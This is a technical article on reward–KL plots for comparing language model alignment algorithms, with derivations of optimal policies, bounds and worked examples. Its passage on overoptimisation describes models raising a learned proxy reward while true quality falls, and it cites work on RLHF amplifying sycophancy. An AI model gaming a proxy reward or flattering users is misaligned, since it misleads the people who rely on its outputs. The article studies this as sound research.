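# Reward–KL frontiers: measuring how efficiently alignment algorithms trade reward against drift from the reference model

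## What a reward–KL plot shows and why it is used

A reward–KL plot is a graph for comparing algorithms that align language models. These algorithms raise a model's reward, the score its responses earn on some measure of quality, and in doing so move the model away from the one it started from. The horizontal axis shows this distance, measured as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the vertical axis shows the average reward. Each aligned model is one point, and an algorithm run at several settings traces a curve. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call such curves the customary way to compare alignment techniques.

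### Policies, rewards and KL

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before alignment training. It has usually already learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written answers. The policy, π, is the model being evaluated, treated as a probability distribution over responses to the same prompts.

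The reward r(x, y) is a number that grades a response. Few qualities people want in a response have a formula, so developers usually train a reward model. Annotators choose the better of two responses, and a second network learns to score the chosen one higher. In the standard version, the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, and a difference of 1 corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and some plots show the gain over the reference model instead of the raw reward.

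A learned reward model captures people's preferences only imperfectly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which training optimises, from the gold reward, which reflects the user's preferences perfectly. Nobody has a gold reward for open-ended text, so experimenters use a substitute, such as a separate reward model that they treat as the truth and keep out of training.

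KL measures drift from the reference model. For each response, take the log-ratio: the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. KL is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log ( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Beirami and colleagues use an example with only two possible responses, each with probability 1/2 under the reference model. One has reward 1 and the other 0. If a policy gives the rewarded response a probability of 3/4, the log-ratio of that response is log(0.75/0.5) = 0.405, and the log-ratio of the other is log(0.25/0.5) = −0.693. The KL is the average of these log-ratios under the policy, 0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 = 0.131 nats (the unit of KL when logarithms are natural). A policy that always gives the rewarded response has a KL of log 2, or 0.693 nats, the largest value possible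 in this example.

KL is zero when the policy and the reference model have the same distribution and positive otherwise, although the log-ratio for a single response can be negative. For responses of realistic length, KL can be large. At 10 nats, responses sampled from the policy are about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, measured by the geometric mean.

### The objective

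Most alignment algorithms aim, directly or indirectly, to maximise

E_{y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

averaged over prompts. The coefficient β sets how much reward one nat of KL costs. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accumulates token by token.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) gives several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's responses varied and close to the text on which the reward model is valid. In the paper's writing tasks, the penalty was also part of the task definition, because the human judges rated only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Researchers also read a small KL as a sign that the model has kept its earlier abilities.

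A slightly larger example shows how the objective compares policies. It splits the unrewarded response into two, each with probability 1/4 under the reference model, and sets β to 0.91.

| Policy | Rewarded response | Unrewarded 1 | Unrewarded 2 | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.58 |
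| B | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.131 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.304 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.87 | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.87 | 0.307 | 0.59 |

Policy B is optimal for this β. It is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β) and normalised. Policy C has the same reward as B but more than twice the KL, because it drops one unrewarded response entirely and leaves the other at its reference probability. C's objective value is lower than the reference model's.

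### The algorithms under comparison

In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. PPO limits how far one update can change the policy by clipping the ratio of new to old probabilities. It uses an additional value function to reduce the variance of its updates (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

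Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a closely related method that doesn't use a value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and credits each one based on how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model and, in its usual form, no new responses during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that a response's reward equals β times its log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. Training is then a classification problem on a fixed set of human comparisons, where the policy is trained to give the preferred response the higher log-ratio.

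Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward, without training the policy. Setting n = 1 gives the reference model, and a larger n generally increases both reward and KL. In the example above, best-of-2 fails to return the rewarded response only when both draws miss it, which happens a quarter of the time. If ties are broken at random, best-of-2 is identical to policy B.

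### Why the final reward is not enough

Average reward alone does not show which of two algorithms is better. Policies D and B have average rewards of 0.87 and 0.75, and each reaches its reward with the least possible KL. D has simply moved further from the reference model, and at β = 0.91 it is the worse of the two. Rafailov and colleagues likewise note that, in real training runs, a slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily desirable. If reward keeps rising with KL, as it did in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, a developer can get a higher reward than a competing algorithm by loosening the KL penalty.

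Algorithms trained with the same β can still end at different KLs. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, raising it when KL was above a target and lowering it when KL was below, by at most 2% at each step. The target was 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. KL also depends on training time. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024), a study of DPO and related methods, reports that, at a fixed β, one can probably reach a chosen KL by training for the right number of steps.

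Sometimes β has little effect. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set it to 0.001 in runs whose KL typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty was usually less than 0.1 units of reward. A difference of 0.1 shifts a predicted preference from 50% to about 52.5%. They suspected that the penalty might be unnecessary.

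One can instead treat KL as a budget and compare algorithms' rewards at equal KL. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) did this for online algorithms, which train on fresh responses from the current policy, and offline ones, which train on a fixed dataset. The online algorithms generally did better at the same KL on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues chose KL rather than computing time as the budget. Because a reward–KL plot doesn't count computing time, best-of-n can look excellent on one even though it must generate n responses for every answer it gives.

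### How to read the plot

Every curve starts at zero KL with the reference model's reward, because a policy with zero KL is the reference model. The optimal curve shows the highest expected reward that any policy can reach at each KL. In the example, it passes through A, B and D and ends at a reward of 1 and a KL of 0.693. It rises steeply at first and then flattens. The first 0.10 increase in reward requires 0.02 nats, while the last 0.13 requires almost 0.39.

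No policy can lie above the optimal curve. For a policy below it, Monteiro Paes and colleagues interpret the vertical gap as reward the policy could have gained at the same KL. Policy C has a reward of 0.75 but could have reached about 0.87, a gap of 0.12. The horizontal gap is the KL the policy could have avoided at the same reward, which for C is 0.17 nats.

An algorithm's frontier consists of the best points it produced over all its runs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). One frontier dominates another if it has the higher reward at every KL where the two can be compared. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) observe in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the optimal policies dominate every other method by definition. Whether one real algorithm dominates another has to be found by experiment. Rafailov and colleagues compared algorithms on a task of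 writing positive film reviews, using 22 training runs across all methods and testing each policy after every 100 steps. DPO's frontier strictly dominated PPO's, even when PPO trained on the true reward, so a poor reward model cannot account for the whole gap. Their plot ranked the algorithms, but it had no optimal curve to show how much DPO could still improve.

When two frontiers cross, one algorithm is better for a small KL budget and the other for a large one. A single number, such as the highest reward reached, would not show this. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a method called ABC earned more reward than ordinary reinforcement learning at almost all values of KL, so the choice between them depends less on the KL budget. The ordinary method's path also bent back because KL rose too far during training and then fell. A line that joins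 checkpoints in order of time is a training path, and only its best points belong to the frontier.

Small differences between frontiers may be noise. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared a new algorithm with PPO by varying the penalty and plotting where each run finished. The points did not rise steadily with KL, which the paper took as a sign of considerable randomness in training. An algorithm with more runs also has an advantage, because it has more chances to produce a good point. Tang and colleagues pooled many settings for the offline algorithm and used one fixed setting for the online algorithm. The online algorithm still did better, which makes its advantage more convincing.

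### Efficiency, convergence and the worth of the reward

Readers of the plot can confuse three questions. One is whether the algorithm was efficient at the KL it used, which depends only on the gap between its point and the optimal curve. By this standard, A, B and D are perfectly efficient and C is not.

A policy can lie on the optimal curve without being the optimum for its β, because each β corresponds to one point on the curve. At β = 0.91 that point is B. Policy A resembles a run stopped too early, and D has gone past the optimum, but neither falls below the curve. A gap below the curve does not necessarily mean that the algorithm is flawed. When Ziegler and colleagues plotted PPO against an estimate of the optimal curve, they found a significant gap after training on 2 million text continuations, but longer training largely closed it.

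An algorithm can pass both tests and still produce a worse model if the reward model gives high scores to bad responses. If the response with reward 1 in the example were fluent but false, every number in the table would stay the same. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with a real reward model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained summarisation policies with PPO at a range of values of β and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. This is overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as a regime where raising the proxy reward lowers the true one.

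An algorithm can achieve more proxy reward at a given KL without achieving more gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that adding a KL penalty to their reinforcement learning increased the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the frontier of gold reward against KL. Readers therefore need to know which reward is on the vertical axis before drawing conclusions from a curve's height.

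### Early history

Ziegler and colleagues applied the KL constraint from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Their paper already contained a reward–KL plot with an optimal curve. They could draw the curve because the reward was a known function, a classifier of positive sentiment, and the model was small, with 124 million parameters. They estimated it by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. At larger KLs the sampling took too much computation, so the estimated curve did not reach the KLs of their most heavily trained policies.

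Stiennon and colleagues applied the KL-penalised method to summarisation with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Besides PPO, they studied selecting the best of the reference model's samples, and plotted the mean reward of the top k of N summaries against a KL of log(N/k).

Bai and colleagues then noticed that reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL in their training runs, which used models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They explained this by considering a small change to the policy. KL grows with the square of the change, because it is at its minimum of zero where the policy equals the reference model. Reward grows in proportion to the change, because nobody has yet optimised the reference model for reward. Reward gain should therefore be proportional to √KL as long as the change stays small. In the example above, the gain divided by √KL is nearly the same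 for policies A (0.70), B (0.69) and D (0.67). Bai and colleagues also pointed out a similar pattern in the sample-selection results of Stiennon and colleagues. As one of their "bolder guesses", they suggested that the straight line might be an upper bound on the reward that reinforcement learning can reach at a given KL.

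## Work out the best possible trade-off

Bai and colleagues guessed that reward can rise no faster than the square root of KL. Because this guess covers every possible policy, we can settle it with the optimal curve but not with training runs alone. We can derive this curve from the reward and the reference model with a short calculation, without training anything. We let the policy be any probability distribution over responses, even one that no network could represent. The calculation is simplest for a single prompt, where we can drop x from the notation.

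### The optimal policy

For a given β, define the policy

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z_β, where Z_β = E_{y∼π_ref} [ exp(r(y)/β) ]

Z_β is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is finite whenever the reward has an upper limit. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, π_β multiplies the odds of the first over the second by exp(1/β), which is about 7 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

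To see why π_β is optimal, take any other policy π and write out its KL from π_β. The logarithm of π_β(y) is log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z_β, so

KL(π ‖ π_β) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E_π[r]/β + log Z_β

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z_β − β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π_β. So π_β is the unique optimum, and the maximum objective is β log Z_β. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states the result as regret. Any other policy's objective is below the maximum by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

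Real networks can represent only some distributions. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that maximising the objective over a restricted set of policies is the same as finding the policy in that set with the smallest KL from π_β. Training with a KL penalty is therefore an attempt to imitate π_β, even though nobody can sample from it directly.

### The slope and shape of the curve

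The log-ratio of a response under the optimal policy is r(y)/β − log Z_β. Averaging it over responses from π_β gives the optimal policy's KL:

KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) = E_{π_β}[r]/β − log Z_β

Each β thus produces one point on the reward–KL plot. To check that no policy lies above the curve through these points, drop the last term of the earlier equation, which can only lower the objective:

E_π[r] ≤ β · log Z_β + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

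The right side plots as a straight line with slope β that meets the vertical axis at β log Z_β. Every policy lies on or below this line and only π_β touches it, so the line is tangent to the optimal curve at π_β, and the curve has slope β there. A developer who trains with β = 0.1 is aiming for the point where one more nat of KL would raise the reward by about 0.1.

There is one such line for every β, and no policy can lie above any of them. The highest reward the lines allow at a given KL is therefore the minimum over all of them. A minimum of straight lines is always concave, so each extra nat of KL adds less reward than the one before.

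Calculus gives the same slope. As 1/β increases, the expected reward of π_β rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance under π_β, and the policy's KL rises at 1/β times that variance. Dividing the first rate by the second gives β. Unless all responses have the same reward, both rates are positive, so lowering β moves the optimal policy up and to the right.

The curve starts out vertical, because a very large β corresponds to a policy very close to the reference model. As β approaches zero, π_β puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, in the same proportions as the reference model. Its KL approaches the negative logarithm of the total probability that the reference model gave those responses, and the curve is flat beyond that value.

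Dymetman works out the whole curve for a pass/fail reward, such as a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem. If the reference model passes with probability p, the smallest KL that gives a pass rate of μ is

μ · log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − p))

At μ = 1 this equals log(1/p), so a perfect pass rate requires a KL divergence of at least 2.3 nats if the reference model passes 10% of the time and 4.6 nats if it passes 1% of the time.

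The effect of a given β varies between experiments. The optimal policy reaches a 90% pass rate at β = 0.23 when the reference model passes 10% of the time, and at twice that value when the reference model passes half the time. Dymetman therefore prefers to specify the target pass rate and work out β from it. The choice of β also depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward is multiplied by 10, β must be multiplied by 10 as well to keep the optimal policies the same.

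### What the gap below the curve measures

The shortfall in the objective combines a difference in reward with a difference in KL:

( E_{π_β}[r] − E_π[r] ) − β · ( KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref) ) = β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

This holds for every β, so one can choose a β that suits the comparison. If the optimal policy has the same KL as π, the second bracket is zero and

E_{π_β}[r] − E_π[r] = β · KL(π ‖ π_β)

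The left side is the vertical gap between a policy and the optimal curve. It equals the slope of the curve times the policy's KL from the optimal policy directly above it. For policy C in the earlier example, the slope is about 0.53 and the KL is about 0.23 nats, which gives the gap of 0.12.

Choosing β so that the rewards match gives the horizontal gap instead:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) − KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) = KL(π ‖ π_β)

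Here β cancels. The KL that a policy wastes is exactly its KL from the cheapest policy with the same reward.

Yang and colleagues use the vertical gap to show that near-optimal policies resemble each other. If a policy stays within a KL budget and its reward is within ε of the best possible, its KL from the optimal policy is at most ε/β. Two different algorithms that both reach the steep part of the curve at the same KL must therefore have learned nearly the same distribution. The guarantee is weak on the flat part. With β = 0.001, a policy only 0.01 below the curve could still be 10 nats from the optimal policy.

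*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) proposes comparing methods by the objective, because it summarises the reward–KL frontier in one number. At a fixed β, the objective ranks policies by their KL from π_β, so it gives lower scores even to policies that lie on the curve at a different point, such as A and D in the earlier example. Comparing efficiency requires the β that matches each policy's own KL.

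Even then, a gap can have two causes, which Dymetman separates. A misspecification gap remains because the network cannot represent the optimal policy, and an optimisation gap remains because training did not find the best policy the network can represent. A better algorithm can close only the optimisation gap. The optimal curve does not account for what the network can represent, so a policy's distance below it is an upper limit on how much better training could help.

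### KL that earns no reward

Policies B and C earned the same reward at very different KLs. The chain rule for KL explains how this can happen. Group the responses by reward, so that all responses with the same reward form one level. The probability of a response is the probability of its level times its probability within the level. The log-ratio is therefore a sum of two logarithms, and averaging over responses from π gives

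KL(π ‖ π_ref) = KL(reward distribution under π ‖ reward distribution under π_ref) + E_{s} [ KL( π(· | r = s) ‖ π_ref(· | r = s) ) ]

where s is the reward of a response drawn from π. The first term, the between-level KL, measures how far the policy has shifted probability from some rewards to others. The within-level KL, the second term, measures how far it has changed the proportions among responses of equal reward.

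Expected reward depends only on the probabilities of the levels, so within-level KL doesn't increase it. The optimal policy has no within-level KL because it multiplies the probabilities of all responses at a level by the same factor. Policy C has 0.17 nats of within-level KL, which accounts for all of the difference between its KL and B's.

The gap below the curve splits the same way. A policy's KL from π_β is the KL between their reward distributions plus the policy's within-level KL. A policy can therefore fall short because it has the wrong mix of rewards, because it has changed the proportions among equally good responses, or both. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking can fall short only in its mix of rewards. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) observe in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n and the optimal policy both reweight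 the reference model by an increasing function of the reward.

Within-level KL becomes large when a policy collapses onto a few phrasings. Suppose a reference model solves a problem half the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over 1,000 wordings. A policy that is always correct has a KL of 0.69 nats if it keeps all the wordings equally likely, and 7.6 nats if it always gives the same one. Both policies earn the maximum reward, but the collapsed one has 6.9 nats more KL.

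With a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, the objective does not favour the varied policy. A penalty favours it, but only by β times the difference in KL. At β = 0.001, the 6.9-nat difference equals 0.007 of reward, so a collapsed policy scores better on the objective if its pass rate is even one percentage point higher. Dymetman argues, as a qualitative prediction rather than a theorem, that this often happens in practice because a network can learn to repeat one correct answer more easily than it can keep thousands in the right proportions. In his toy experiment, a deliberately limited model put 97% of its probability on one of nine valid sequences at β = 0.1.

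Some of this narrowing may be harmless. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) treats moving probability from failed to successful responses as successful learning. It uses "collapse" only for the loss of distinct valid strategies, so a policy that keeps its strategies but standardises its wording has not collapsed. Within-level KL includes both lost strategies and standardised wording, so a policy can lie well below the optimal curve merely because its wording has become more uniform.

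Learned reward models rarely give two different responses exactly the same score, so each reward level may contain only one response, in which case the within-level KL is zero by definition. To avoid this, one can group responses into narrow bands of reward. The chain rule holds for any grouping, and changes within a band can alter the expected reward by no more than the band's width.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) groups responses by the perspective they express, such as individualist or collectivist, instead of by reward. It finds the policy that lowers the objective least while keeping the mix of perspectives close to a chosen target. That policy changes only how often each perspective appears and keeps the optimal policy's distribution of responses within each. If the optimal policy expressed one of two perspectives 95% of the time, restoring an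 even split would lower the objective by 0.83β, the same as the penalty for 0.83 nats of KL.

### Two formulas for the largest possible gain

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the reward that the optimal policy gains over the reference model. They start from the same rearrangement of the optimal policy's formula as DPO:

r(y) = β · log( π_β(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z_β

Averaging over responses from π_β gives β · KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + β log Z_β. Averaging over responses from the reference model gives −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_β) + β log Z_β. Subtracting cancels the constant:

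E_{π_β}[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] = β · ( KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π_β) )

The sum of the two directions of KL is called the Jeffreys divergence. Both terms are visible on the plot, where the tangent at π_β starts β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_β) above the reference model's reward and then rises by β · KL(π_β ‖ π_ref) before it reaches the curve.

The formula holds for any reward distribution with a finite Z_β, but it doesn't predict the gain in advance, because both KLs involve the optimal policy. An equivalent formula needs only the reference model. The mean of any quantity g(y) under π_β is its mean under the reference model after weighting each response by exp(r(y)/β)/Z_β, so

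E_{π_β}[g] − E_{π_ref}[g] = Cov_{π_ref} ( g, exp(r/β) ) / Z_β

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proved this version for any g, three months before Monteiro Paes and colleagues published theirs. Setting g equal to the reward gives the height of the optimal curve, and researchers can use this form to estimate the curve for a real model from samples.

Other choices of g show the side effects of perfect optimisation. If g is response length and the longest responses tend to have the highest rewards, the optimal policy produces longer responses. The optimal curve doesn't show this change because it measures only reward and KL. If g is the gold reward and r the proxy, the formula gives the change in gold reward. As β falls, the weights exp(r/β) concentrate on the few responses with the highest proxy rewards. If the gold reward disagrees with the proxy on those responses, it can fall under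 heavy optimisation even when the two agree on typical responses.

### When reward grows with the square root of KL

Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. Reweighting a Gaussian by exp(r/β) moves its mean up by σ²/β and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The normalising constant satisfies log Z_β = m/β + σ²/(2β²). Putting these into the formula for the optimal policy's KL gives

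KL = σ²/(2β²) and gain = σ²/β

Eliminating β leaves

gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

With σ = 1, a gain of 2 requires 2 nats of KL, a gain of 4 requires 8 nats and a gain of 8 requires 32 nats. The two directions of KL are equal in this case, so the formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues gives the same answer, β × 2 × σ²/(2β²) = σ²/β.

For rewards that are not Gaussian, the square-root law can still hold as an upper bound. A reward is sub-Gaussian with constant σ if, for every number t,

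log E_{π_ref} [ exp( t · (r − m) ) ] ≤ t²σ²/2

Informally, the reward's tails under the reference model are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Setting t = 1/β and substituting into the tangent-line inequality shows that any policy's gain is at most β · KL + σ²/(2β). This bound holds for every β and is tightest at β = σ/√(2 · KL), where it equals σ√(2 · KL).

Mroueh (2024) proves this bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, later published with Apoorva Nitsure as co-author. The proof confirms Bai and colleagues' guess for sub-Gaussian rewards. Mroueh stresses that no algorithm can exceed the bound, because it depends only on the rewards of the reference model's responses.

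The constant σ in the bound is at least as large as the reward's standard deviation, and much larger when success is rare. If the reference model passes a test 1% of the time, the standard deviation of its reward is about 0.10. With σ = 0.10, the bound would limit the gain to 0.30 at a KL of 4.6 nats, but the optimal policy gains 0.99 there. The correct σ is about 0.33. Plotting σ√(2 · KL) with the measured standard deviation as σ can therefore make the limit look far lower than it is.

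For any reward with an upper limit, the optimal gain at small KL is approximately σ√(2 · KL), where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. This formula gives the constant, σ√2, that Bai and colleagues did not specify in their argument about small changes. In the two-response example, σ is 0.5, so the predicted ratio of gain to √KL is 0.71, and policy A's ratio was 0.70.

Heavier tails allow the gain to grow faster. If the rewards have an exponential upper tail with scale c, Z_β is infinite for every β at or below c. The slope of the optimal curve therefore stays above c, so the gain grows at least in proportion to KL. For a class of such rewards, Mroueh proves an upper bound on the gain of σ√(2 · KL) + c · KL. A real model with a maximum response length has finitely many possible responses, so its curve must eventually flatten.

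These results qualify the claim by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that their formula disproves the square-root scaling seen in earlier experiments. The formula shows that the curve is not exactly a square root for every reward, but it reduces to the square-root law for Gaussian rewards, and the law remains a valid upper bound for sub-Gaussian rewards. With Gaussian rewards, the optimal policy also achieves the earlier bound at every KL, although their paper calls that bound unachievable. Mroueh's bound is √(2σ² · KL), but their paper quotes it as √(σ · KL), which gives the wrong curve when plotted.

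*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* applies the same argument to gold reward, in a simplified model where each response's gold reward is an independent Gaussian draw. In this model, the amount of preference data also limits the gain. With M comparisons, the gain is at most σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The paper's largest dataset has 300,000 comparisons, so even with p = 1, the bound on gold reward would stop rising at about 13 nats of KL, however well the policy optimised the proxy.

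### Averaging over many prompts

A reward–KL plot normally shows averages over a set of prompts, and each prompt has its own optimal curve. The best policy for the whole set has the highest average reward at a given average KL, and its KL can differ from prompt to prompt.

Suppose that, at the policy's current KL, the curve for one prompt has a slope of 2 and the curve for another has a slope of 0.5. Moving 0.1 nats from the flatter curve to the steeper one leaves the average KL unchanged, loses about 0.05 reward on one prompt and gains about 0.2 on the other. Such trades can improve the average reward until the slopes are equal. The slope is β, so the best policy uses the same β for every prompt and lets KL vary between prompts. Mroueh obtains the same result by placing a single constraint on the average KL, which gives all prompts the same multiplier.

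The standard training objective already has this property, since it applies one β to the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues instead define their optimal policy with a separate KL limit for each prompt. Giving every prompt the same limit produces a valid policy, but its average reward is usually lower.

The Gaussian case shows by how much. In one example, two equally common prompts have rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the average KL is 5 nats.

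| Allocation | KL on prompt 1 | KL on prompt 2 | Gain on prompt 1 | Gain on prompt 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same KL | 5 | 5 | 3.16 | 9.49 | 6.32 |
| Same β (0.71) | 1 | 9 | 1.41 | 12.73 | 7.07 |

Sharing β across prompts raises the average gain by 12%. In general, the average gain is proportional to the mean of the prompts' standard deviations when every prompt has the same KL, and to their root mean square when every prompt has the same β. The root mean square is larger whenever the standard deviations differ.

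To draw the optimal curve for a set of prompts, one should therefore use the same β for every prompt, average the reward and the KL over prompts, plot that point, and repeat for other values of β. Averaging the prompts' curves at equal KL gives a curve that is too low, so a good algorithm could appear to beat the optimum. The gap identity also holds for the correct curve, so at equal average KL, a policy's average reward falls short of the optimum by β times its average KL from the optimal policies.

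The shared β also makes the result sensitive to the scale of the reward on each prompt. Doubling the spread of the rewards for one prompt changes the optimal policy, and in the Gaussian case quadruples the KL on that prompt, though adding a constant to all of them has no effect. If a reward model exaggerates the differences between responses to certain prompts, most of the optimal policy's KL will come from those prompts.

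Win rate against the reference model avoids this problem. Gui and colleagues replace each response's reward with its quantile, the probability that a fresh response from the reference model would score no higher. The average quantile is the policy's win rate. If ties are negligible, quantiles have the same uniform distribution on every prompt, so every prompt has the same optimal curve and a shared β also means a shared KL. With c = 1/β, the curve is

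win rate = ( (c − 1)eᶜ + 1 ) / ( c(eᶜ − 1) )

KL = c · (win rate) − log( (eᶜ − 1)/c )

At c = 5, for example, the optimal policy wins 81% of comparisons with a KL divergence of 0.65 nats from the reference model, whatever the prompt or the reward model. The drawback of this uniformity is that a win counts the same whether the response is slightly better or far better.

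## Test an algorithm on small problems that can be solved exactly

The optimal curve depends only on the reference model's probabilities and the rewards. If a prompt has only a few possible responses, one can list them all and calculate reward, KL and the optimal policy exactly by summing over them. If an algorithm's point then falls below the curve, the algorithm is suboptimal, because neither sampling error nor a badly estimated curve can explain the gap. With a real language model, either could usually explain it.

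### The procedure

The experimenter first chooses the responses and gives each one a reference probability and a reward. They then draw the optimal curve by calculating the reward and KL of the optimal policy at about 50 values of β, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

The next step is to run the algorithm at several values of β, starting each run from the reference model, and to calculate reward and KL at each checkpoint from the policy's probability for every response, even if the algorithm learned from samples.

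The final check is to measure the KL between the trained policy π and the optimal policy π_β in both directions. KL(π ‖ π_β) determines the shortfall in the objective, but it can stay small when π almost never gives a response that π_β keeps. KL(π_β ‖ π) is more sensitive to such omissions, and is infinite if π never gives the response. Comparing π with the optimal policy at the training β shows whether the run reached its target, and comparing it with the optimal policy that has the same KL from the reference model shows how efficient the run was. The optimal policy in the limit β = 0 is a poor choice for comparison. With a pass/fail reward it never fails, so, as Dymetman points out, KL(π ‖ π_0) is infinite for any policy that sometimes fails.

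On small problems, the exact gradient can also be computed. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) uses a bandit, a problem with a single decision, in which each of 100 arms represents a response. It compares estimates of the KL gradient, usually from four samples, with the exact gradient over 100 independent runs. If an algorithm reaches the curve with exact gradients but not with sampled ones, the shortfall comes from the estimates.

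One can test DPO in a similar way by replacing its dataset with exact preference probabilities. Under the standard preference model, for example, a response with reward 0.95 beats one with reward 0.60 in 58.7% of comparisons. With the exact probability for every pair, DPO's loss is lowest at π_β. If training converges anywhere else, either the code is wrong or the policy cannot represent the optimum.

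Some problems with many responses also have exact solutions. Yang and colleagues analyse a reference model that draws each token independently, with a reward that adds up over tokens. The optimal policy then also draws its tokens independently, and its KL is the KL per token times the length. Their example has three possible tokens, so there are 59,049 responses of length 10, but the optimal policy can be described with three token probabilities. If its KL is 0.11 nats per token, its total KL at that length is 1.1 nats. Varying the length is a good way to check that an implementation adds up the KL penalty correctly.

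### An example with three responses

Beirami and colleagues give an example with three responses, ordered from worst to best, with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 under the reference model. The reward is the chance of beating a fresh response from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. The worst response can only tie with itself, so its reward is 0.3/2 = 0.15. The middle one beats the worst and ties with itself, for a reward of 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.60, and the best one gets 0.9 + 0.1/2 = 0.95. The paper prints 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 instead, which contradicts its definition. Those values would give the reference model a win rate of 0.635 against itself, when it must be 0.5.

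Best-of-4 returns the worst response only if all four draws are the worst, which has probability 0.3⁴ = 0.0081. The probability that no draw is the best response is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so best-of-4 returns the middle response with probability 0.6561 − 0.0081 = 0.6480. It returns the best response with the remaining probability, 0.3439.

We find the optimal policy with the same KL by adjusting β until the KLs match, at β = 0.235. The factors exp(reward/β) are 1.89, 12.85 and 56.97. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities and dividing the products by their sum, 13.97, gives the optimal policy in the table.

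| Policy | Worst | Middle | Best | Reward | KL (nats) | Highest reward at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 0.717 | 0.445 | 0.724 |
| Rewind-and-repeat | 0 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.650 | 0.357 | 0.702 |
| Optimal, β = 0.235 | 0.041 | 0.552 | 0.408 | 0.724 | 0.445 | 0.724 |

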